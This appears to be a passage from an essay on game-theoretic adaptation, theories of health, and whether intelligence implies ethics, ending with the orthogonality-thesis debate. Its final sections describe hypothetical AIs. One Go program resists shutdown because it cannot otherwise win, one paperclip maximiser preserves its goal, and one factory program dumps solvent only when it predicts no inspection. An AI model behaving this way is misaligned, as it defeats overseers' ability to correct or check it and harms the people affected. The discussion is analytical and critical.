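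In exchange for this safety, Cepheus doesn't take full advantage of weak opponents. An earlier program, Hyperborean 2009, lost 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus but would have lost 440.8 to an opponent designed to beat it. Cepheus therefore won only about 4% of what such an opponent would have won. It still did well against people, because many mistakes in poker lose money even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. Over about 3.6 million hands on a public website, Cepheus won an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

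Match results are a poor guide to exploitability. Hyperborean 2009 lost slightly less to Cepheus than the 2008 version did (18.9 against 22.5), but it was much more exploitable (440.8 against 266.8).

### Extorting a player who adapts

When players can gain by cooperating, a guaranteed minimum score may be worth little. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who always defects is sure to get at least 1 point a round, but misses the 3 points each player could get if both cooperated.

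In the repeated game, players can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered policies that force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does:

s_X − 1 = χ × (s_Y − 1)

Here s_X is the extortioner's average score, s_Y is the other player's, and χ is the extortion factor. When χ is 3, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection score is three times the other player's. One policy that achieves this uses only the result of the previous round.

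| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Anything the adapting player does to increase its own score increases the extortioner's by three times as much. The adapting player does best by cooperating every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, so the adapting player averages 3 × 7/11, or 1.91, points per round, and the extortioner averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11, or 3.73.

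Press and Dyson tested this in simulations with an extortion factor of 5. The other player adjusted its policy in small steps that raised its own score. In all ten runs shown, it eventually gave the extortioner the maximum score of 3.94 and got only 1.59 itself. Press and Dyson also proved that remembering more rounds than the extortioner does wouldn't help the other player.

Given that the extortioner won't change, the other player is right to adapt, since 1.91 is better than 1. But its readiness to adapt makes extortion profitable. If it always played tit-for-tat instead, copying the other player's last move, the two average scores would be equal in the long run, and the only equal scores that satisfy the extortioner's formula are 1 and 1. An extortioner who noticed this could do better by cooperating instead, which would bring both players 3. Each player would therefore prefer the other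 to adapt.

Press and Dyson conclude that only a player with a theory of mind has a reason to refuse extortion, because such a player realises that the extortioner might change policy in response. But if the extortioner has fixed her policy, refusing only hurts both players.

### Extortion in a population

An extortioner never scores lower than its opponent in the long run, but extortion won't necessarily spread. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) points out that extortioners can control only the matches they play in. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 each, but when an extortioner plays either a tit-for-tat player or another extortioner, both get 1. If 10% of a large population plays tit-for-tat and the rest are extortioners, tit-for-tat players average 1.2 and extortioners average 1, so tit-for-tat will spread even though it never wins a match.

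More general studies reached similar conclusions. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that policies like those Press and Dyson discovered are unstable under evolution and turn into less coercive ones. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) identified a generous version that forgives opponents who defect. This version did well in all but the smallest populations and could replace uncooperative policies.

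Extortion is more likely to succeed when extortioners don't have to play each other. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), they can avoid this when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. Extortion can also work on people. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computers, and extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew their opponent was a computer. Perhaps they saw little point in punishing a machine that wouldn't learn from it.

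The evolutionary reply shows that extortion is a poor policy for a whole population, but that is less reassuring for an individual learner facing one determined extortioner.

### Exploiting a learner without regrets

Some learning methods guarantee "no regret", which means that over many rounds, no single action played every time would have done noticeably better on average than the learner did.

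In zero-sum games, this makes adapting safe. In rock, paper, scissors, the payoffs of the three moves add up to 0 whatever the opponent plays. At least one move would therefore have averaged 0 or more over the whole match, and a learner without regret must do almost as well as that move. Against the opponent who favours rock, it will average close to 0.25 a round. Over 10,000 rounds, multiplicative weights, a standard method, falls short of the best single move by at most about 0.015 a round in expectation. This learner is nearly as safe as equal random play, and it also exploits weak opponents, which equal random play can't do.

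The guarantee is weaker in other games. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a player, the optimizer, who knows that the opponent is learning. The table shows the paper's example, with 0.01 in place of a very small number. The optimizer chooses the row and gets the first payoff in each cell, and the learner chooses the column and gets the second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
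|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose first that the optimizer announces a fixed policy and the learner then picks the best reply. The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2 a round. The most the optimizer can get this way is called the Stackelberg value of the game, and here it is 0.

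The optimizer can do much better by changing its policy halfway through. Suppose the two play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the column that would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds, after which Left would have earned the learner a total of 5, Right 0 and Middle −500. It then switches to Bottom. Left's total falls below 0 after about six rounds, but Middle's takes all 500 remaining rounds to climb back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for nearly all of the second half, and the optimizer gets 2 in each of those rounds, which averages about 0.99 a round over the whole game.

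The learner has almost no regret, because none of the three columns would have earned it more than 0 in total. But it would have earned nearly 500 more by playing Middle every time it played Right. A stricter standard, "no swap regret", also rules out large gains from replacements like this. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can't do noticeably better than the Stackelberg value against a learner that meets this standard. The same is true against any no-regret learner if the game is constant-sum (a slight generalisation of zero-sum) or if the learner has only two actions.

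To plan this kind of manipulation, the optimizer needs to know the learner's payoffs. It can find out how the learner responds by playing against it, but this may take a very long time. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example game in which the number of rounds needed to find the best policy to commit to grows exponentially with the number of actions, if the learner favors actions with the highest total past payoffs. In the same game, the number grows much more slowly against a learner with no swap regret, which is also better protected against manipulation.

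An optimizer can also do worse against several learners than against one. Against a single no-regret learner, it can get at least about the Stackelberg value under mild assumptions. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer gets less than that.

Adaptation is therefore not always a weakness against other players. How exploitable a learner is depends on how it learns and whether the game lets an opponent gain by steering it.

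### Winning with fewer options

An extra option never hurts an agent acting alone, as long as it chooses well, but it can hurt when others react to the options the agent has. The economist Thomas Schelling writes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller could sell it to someone else for $16,000. Any price in between benefits both. If they settle on $18,000, each gains $2,000.

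Suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, $2,000 more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse. The seller can see this and has nothing to gain by holding out for more than $16,000. At that price the buyer gains $4,000, twice as much as before, because he would now lose money by paying more.

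The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer can't cancel it. If the seller has already made a similar bet against accepting less than $20,000, there will be no sale and both will lose. Someone who thinks that options are always useful could point out that making the bet was itself an extra option, but the buyer benefited from it only by giving up other options.

A policy that never changes can work in the same way as the bet. If everyone knows that a player will always play tit-for-tat, others gain nothing by trying to extort it, and their best response is to cooperate. A player who might give in under pressure has to convince others that it won't. But being unable to change helps only if the fixed policy is a good one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can only play paper loses every round to anyone who knows this.

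### Learning what others want

The games discussed so far have fixed rules and payoffs, which favours fixed policies. Computing Cepheus's policy for one game took months, and that policy would be useless in a game with different cards and bets. If games keep changing, a player may do better by learning what stays true of the other players across games.

*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) shows when evolution favours players who learn others' preferences. In the simplest version of the model, the first player goes left or right. Each direction leads to a pair of outcomes, and the second player chooses one. The first player knows its own payoff from each outcome but not which outcomes the second player prefers.

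For example, suppose the outcomes on the left are worth 4 and 1 to the first player, and those on the right are worth 3 and 2. If the second player is equally likely to prefer either outcome in each pair, both directions are worth 2.5 on average. A first player that knows the second player's preferences can go left when this will lead to the 4 and right otherwise, which raises its average to 3.25.

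New outcomes keep appearing in the model, and they create new games. Naive players treat each new game as unrelated to the ones they have seen. Sophisticated players have far less to learn, because they watch which outcomes second players choose and use this to predict what those players will choose in games nobody has played before.

| Number of outcomes | Possible games | Pairs of outcomes to compare |
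|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 45 |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | 4,950 |

Any of n outcomes can appear in each of a game's four final positions, so there are n⁴ possible games but only n(n − 1)/2 pairs of outcomes. One more outcome adds about 4n³ games but only n pairs. Suppose the players play about n^α games before the next outcome appears. If α is between 1 and 3, they have enough time to learn nearly all the preferences but far too little to learn the games one by one. Robalino and Robson prove that within this range, the sophisticated players who make the best use of what they know eventually take over the population, even if sophistication carries a small penalty in every game.

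If α is below 1, new outcomes arrive too quickly for anyone to keep up, and sophistication gives no clear advantage. If α is above 3, naive players in this version have seen most games before and may do just as well as sophisticated ones. Even a small drawback to sophistication could then let naive players do better. As with learning about the weather, learning about other players is most useful when things change at a moderate rate.

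This result is more favourable to adaptation than the work on extortion, partly because players in the model have no reason to mislead each other. Each population is large and players meet at random, so one player's choices don't affect what others learn. In a small group whose members meet repeatedly, a player might hide its preferences to influence another's later choices.

Some real animals seem to mislead each other. Robalino and Robson mention that when vervet monkeys are losing a fight with another group, one of them sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys run away. The caller may understand that the others are afraid of leopards, or it may just be repeating something that once worked by accident. Only the first explanation would suggest that it could invent a different trick in a new situation.

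### An intelligence score for chess

In *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, Ismail (2022) proposes a Game Intelligence score that measures the intelligence of people and programs by how they play a game, and applies it to chess. The score rises with a better result and a stronger opponent, and falls with larger mistakes, as judged by a chess program. Like IQ scores, Game Intelligence scores are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

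In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen has the highest average score, 161. Viswanathan Anand scored 159, although his mistakes were very slightly smaller than Carlsen's. Ismail suggests that Carlsen's style leads his opponents to make more mistakes. Counting only a player's own errors would not measure this effect.

The score measures how well a player did against particular chess opponents. Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, it doesn't average over many environments, and it doesn't show whether the player could learn another game. A fixed program can score very high. The chess program Stockfish, for example, averages 172.

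The score also becomes unreliable when the player is better than the program evaluating it, because the program may count a brilliant move as a mistake. A player could then raise its expected score by deliberately choosing a worse move. This already matters for machines, since the strongest chess programs in Ismail's data appear better than the programs that evaluated them.

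## Whether a wider operating range is good, and for whom

When the poker program Cepheus wins a hand, its opponent loses the same amount, so the program's skill is good for one player and bad for the other. Ethical conclusions are nevertheless drawn from the proposal in the 2019 discussion thread that states it, using the idea of health. The full argument needs several different kinds of claims.

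| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Whatever lets a system operate in more situations for longer adds to its health | A definition of health, and a disputed one |
| Intelligence is what lets a system operate in more situations for longer | The proposal's definition of intelligence |
| Intelligence therefore adds to a system's health | Follows from the two definitions |
| A system's health is good for it | Needs argument, unless "health" already means a good state |
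| What is good for the system is ethical | Needs argument |
| To be intelligent is therefore to be ethical | Follows only if all the other claims are true |

The two definitions may be poor ones even though evidence can't refute them. A winter coat lets its owner operate in colder places for longer, but buying one doesn't make anyone healthier. To exclude such cases, a supporter of the definitions would have to count only changes to the system itself.

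It is also unclear what it means for something to be good for a machine. Oil is good for an engine because it helps the engine do what its owner wants. Unless a thermostat has interests of its own, nothing is bad for it in the way illness is bad for a child.

### Four accounts of health

Philosophers of medicine have a similar dispute about health. Some judge health by whether the parts of the body work normally, some by whether a person can achieve their goals, and others by how well the person copes with change.

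A well-managed chronic illness shows how these accounts differ. Suppose a man has severe haemophilia A, so his blood lacks working factor VIII, a protein that helps it clot. He regularly injects emicizumab, a drug that does the protein's job. He works, travels and rarely bleeds.

Under the philosopher Christopher Boorse's theory of health, the man isn't healthy. The theory, as described in *Understanding the Concept of Health* (Nordenfelt, 2007), defines health as the absence of disease. A part of the body functions normally if it makes the contribution to survival and reproduction that is statistically typical for the person's species, sex and age group. A disease is, roughly, an internal state that reduces some function below its typical efficiency. The man's body still makes no working factor VIII, so he has a disease however well his life is going.

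The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes the philosopher Rachel Cooper's objection that people whose drugs control a chronic condition have a disease but function normally. She argues that a definition of disease should therefore refer to a disposition to malfunction. To apply this to the man, we have to ask what would happen if he stopped his injections. Like a measure of operating range, the amended definition depends on situations the person isn't in.

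Boorse wants his definition to be free of value judgements. If it is, we need a further argument to show that health is good for anyone. Daniel Hausman, who defends a similar view, distinguishes health from the value of health, which is what health contributes to a person's well-being. A slightly weak sense of smell might make someone less healthy without making their life noticeably worse.

Lennart Nordenfelt defines health by goals. A person is completely healthy if, in standard circumstances, their body and mind give them the second-order ability to achieve all their vital goals. Vital goals are the ones a person must achieve to be minimally happy in the long run, and achieving all of them is enough for that happiness. A second-order ability is the ability to acquire an ability, so people who can't swim only because they never had lessons aren't unhealthy.

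By this definition, the man with haemophilia can be completely healthy if standard circumstances include a supply of emicizumab, but is probably ill if they don't. As with operating range, the answer depends on which environments we include.

Goal-based definitions of health also need a standard for the goals. Otherwise, someone with very low ambitions will count as healthy just because those ambitions are easy to achieve. The philosopher Kenneth Richman suggests using the goals a person would choose if they were perfectly rational and knew everything about themselves and their surroundings. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this may turn a theory of health into a theory of well-being in general.

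The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem gives the account closest to the proposal in *The Normal and the Pathological*, an essay from the early 1950s. He describes health as a capacity to tolerate variation, and disease as life in a "shrunken" environment, a phrase he takes from the neurologist Kurt Goldstein. For Canguilhem, a healthy person's body can work in several stable ways, which he calls "norms".

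*From technique to normativity* recounts Canguilhem's example of a nanny who fell ill when she moved to the mountains. Canguilhem wrote that nobody has to live at high altitude, but it is better to be able to, because one day it may be unavoidable. He ranked one norm above another if the first allows everything the second allows and also what the second rules out. This ranking resembles the earlier way of ranking systems without weighting their environments.

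By this standard, emicizumab has made the man healthier, but he is still less healthy than most people. He would be in danger if he lost his supply of the drug on a long expedition. Canguilhem warns that stable surroundings can make a person's way of living seem more secure than it is, and he mentions haemophilia as a condition that human society compensates for. But Canguilhem wouldn't accept that adaptation is optional, because for him health also includes the ability to get through a crisis and establish a new order in the body.

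Machteld Huber and colleagues (2011) criticised the World Health Organization's 1948 definition of health, which requires complete physical, mental and social well-being. *Communities as co-producers in integrated care* explains that they thought this definition classed most people as unhealthy and encouraged too much medical treatment. *Letting people flourish* quotes their alternative, "the ability to adapt and to self-manage" when facing physical, emotional and social challenges. The man with haemophilia does well by this standard, since he manages his own treatment and has built a life around it.

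*Can hemophilia be cured?* describes a case in which coping and normal function may conflict. Gene therapy aims to make the body produce its own clotting factor. But in interviews, some Dutch people with haemophilia A said they would rather have the drug emicizumab, at least given the results of gene therapy so far. They expected more freedom with emicizumab, and feared that after gene therapy they would count as having only mild haemophilia and lose permission to keep clotting factor at home for emergencies. If gene therapy brings a patient's clotting closer to normal, Boorse's definition favours it, while Huber's favours whichever treatment leaves the patient better able to cope.

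Researchers later expanded Huber's idea of health to six dimensions, including quality of life and a sense of meaning. Health in this broader sense is more obviously good for a person, but only because the definition now includes much of what makes a life good.

A supporter of the proposal can therefore cite Canguilhem for the claim that a wider range adds to health, but must then accept adaptation as part of health. Under Boorse's definition, the claim is sometimes false. Contraceptive pills, for example, give many women more control over their lives but interfere with typical functioning.

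### The parasite and its host

Even if a wider range makes a system healthier, and health is good for it, the result may be bad for others. For example, some parasites do best by keeping their hosts alive and others by killing them.

The lambda virus, which infects the bacterium *E. coli*, can reproduce in two ways. It can insert its DNA into the bacterium's, so that the bacterium copies both whenever it divides, or it can make about a hundred copies of itself and burst the bacterium to release them. Damage to the bacterium's DNA often makes the virus switch from the first way to the second.

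A calculation shows why switching can benefit a parasite. Suppose the parasite can produce 5 offspring a day for as long as its host lives, or 100 at once by killing the host. Sparing the host produces more offspring only if the host would live more than 20 more days. The table assumes that half the hosts have 10 days left to live and half have 40.

| Parasite's policy | Offspring, host with 10 days left | Offspring, host with 40 days left | Average |
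|---|---|---|---|
| Always spare the host | 50 | 200 | 125 |
| Always kill the host | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kill only hosts with 10 days left | 100 | 200 | 150 |

The parasite does best with an adaptive policy of killing only the hosts with 10 days left, which are half of all hosts. Switching to this policy harms hosts if the parasite used to spare them all, but helps them if it used to kill them all.

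A supporter of the proposal could reply that a parasite can't last long if it kills all its hosts, so parasites that last will tend to be less harmful. This is true if hosts are scarce and the parasite has nowhere else to go. But when two strains infect the same host, the less harmful strain gains little by sparing the host if the other strain kills it anyway. The more harmful strain can therefore spread even if it reduces the number of hosts for both.

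A system can keep others alive and still treat them badly. An egg farmer needs living hens, but may keep them in small cages where they can't spread their wings. What is good for one system is sometimes good for others, as when a bee that finds more flowers also pollinates more of them, but we have to show this case by case.

### Sternberg's adaptive intelligence

We could guarantee that intelligence benefits others by making that benefit part of the definition. Sternberg (2019) largely does this in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*. He defines adaptive intelligence as intelligence that serves biological adaptation, so behaviour that threatens the survival of the species or leaves future generations an uninhabitable planet counts against it.

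Sternberg includes more than survival in adaptation. He also includes the ability to change one's environment or find a new one. Cockroaches have existed for roughly 300 million years, but they are much worse than people at both, so he can rank people above cockroaches even if cockroaches outlast us.

Sternberg is mainly concerned with people who score well on intelligence tests and use their abilities destructively. He points out that IQs rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, yet people also built nuclear weapons, overused antibiotics and damaged the climate. His earlier theory of successful intelligence included wisdom alongside creative, analytical and practical skills. But someone who designed a weapon to destroy civilisation, made sure it worked and planned its delivery perfectly could still have scored highly on everything except wisdom. He now regards that theory as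 only a partial solution.

The main objection to adaptive intelligence is that it settles a factual question by choosing a definition. Sternberg discusses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no aliens have reached Earth although the universe is so vast. One suggested answer is that advanced civilisations destroy themselves first. He objects that intelligence is adaptive by definition, so this answer fails to explain how intelligence could be fatal. But whether civilisations that build reactors and rockets tend to destroy themselves doesn't depend on whether we call them intelligent.

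Sternberg replies to the related objection that his definition depends on values. He argues that ordinary intelligence tests do too, because someone had to decide that continuing a number series is a better sign of intelligence than preventing a disaster. This is a fair criticism of those tests, but it doesn't answer the objection about wording. Sternberg cites evidence that general intelligence poorly predicts people's views on climate change, which researchers could discover only because they measured the two separately.

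Sternberg's definition can also make a failure of cooperation look like a failure of intelligence. Suppose 1,000 boats are overfishing the same sea. A captain who stays in port saves too few fish to make a difference and loses a day's income. The captains may all understand the problem perfectly and still need an enforced quota. Their behaviour would be unintelligent by this definition, but making each captain cleverer might not save the fish.

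Biological survival also differs from the common good. Sternberg says his arguments apply whether adaptation means the survival of a species or of an individual's genes. But a conqueror who kills his rivals and fathers hundreds of children is very well adapted in the second sense.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nearly any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very capable machine could use these skills to cure diseases or to count grains of sand.

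Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. If intelligence means operating in more situations for longer, a system that wants to destroy itself immediately is another exception, because it can't score well for duration. Many harmful goals are still compatible with intelligence, including any that require the system to keep running.

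The thesis is compatible with some goals being irrational or immoral. Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to slight pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no position on whether this is irrational, but says the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants. Similarly, an agent could plan brilliantly but lack some other faculty needed to understand moral truths.

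*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people treat this claim about what is possible as a claim about what is likely, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. This objection matters for estimating the danger from AI, but it matters less for the argument from intelligence to ethics, because a single possible agent that is intelligent and unethical would show that intelligence doesn't guarantee ethics.

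### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual argument for risk from AI relies on an ambiguity. They reconstruct it from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that such AI threatens humanity's existence. They think the first premise is true only of general intelligence, which is like human intelligence and includes the ability to question one's goals, and the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to achieve a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

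Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that plays Go. As long as it considers only the board, it is no threat to humanity. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system that can take such a wide view would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. People sometimes reflect on their goals and change them.

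The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent system could think about whether its goal was worth pursuing, but it would need a standard for deciding. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers protecting ecosystems instead. If keeping its goal would produce a billion paperclips and switching would produce a thousand, it will keep its goal, because it still judges by the number of paperclips.

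Häggström allows exceptions. In one example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and its paperclips unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. In return, the more powerful AI promises to make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees to change its goal because this leads to more paperclips.

Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a statement and being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon consists of green cheese, because this is false. "Killing all humans has negative utility" may also be false if "utility" means the number of Go games the agent wins. Häggström therefore thinks that the agent's intelligence might prevent it from reaching some moral conclusions.

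This reply works only if there is no objective morality that would change the agent's goal. Häggström says morality could do this only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He is sceptical, but he concedes that his argument is partly circular, since it assumes that an agent's final goals can be stable. An objective morality also might not protect people. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace us with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

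Häggström's reply seems to answer the charge of ambiguity, because being able to consider a moral question doesn't by itself provide a motive to act on the answer. But the reply doesn't show how often real systems would keep harmful goals. The fact that people change their goals isn't decisive either, since Häggström suggests that we do so partly because we don't know clearly what our goals are.

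Müller and Cannon accept that very capable instrumental AI could cause serious and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly. They deny only that this damage would be the result of general superintelligence.

### What a new definition leaves unchanged

Suppose a program runs a chemical factory solely to maximise profit. It is good at forecasting demand, negotiating with suppliers and predicting when inspectors will visit. When it doesn't expect an inspection, it pours used solvent into the river.

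| Meaning of intelligence | Is the program intelligent? | What it does with the solvent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating in more situations for longer | Yes, if it can keep going through many changes | Pours it into the river |
| Skill at achieving its goals (Bostrom) | Yes | Pours it into the river |
| General intelligence (Müller and Cannon) | Only if it can also reflect on its goals | Pours it into the river |
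| Adaptive intelligence (Sternberg) | Less so, if the pollution threatens human survival | Pours it into the river |

The last column stays the same because what the program does depends on its policy and what it observes, not on what we call it. If we reserved the word "intelligent" for programs that would never poison a river, we could call this one "capable" instead, but the people who live downstream would need just as much protection from it.

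A definition can still affect which systems people build or buy. If the factory's owners had used Sternberg's definition to choose between programs, they would have had a reason to check what each one did to the river. They might then have bought one that paid for safe disposal, and the river would be cleaner because that program followed a different policy.
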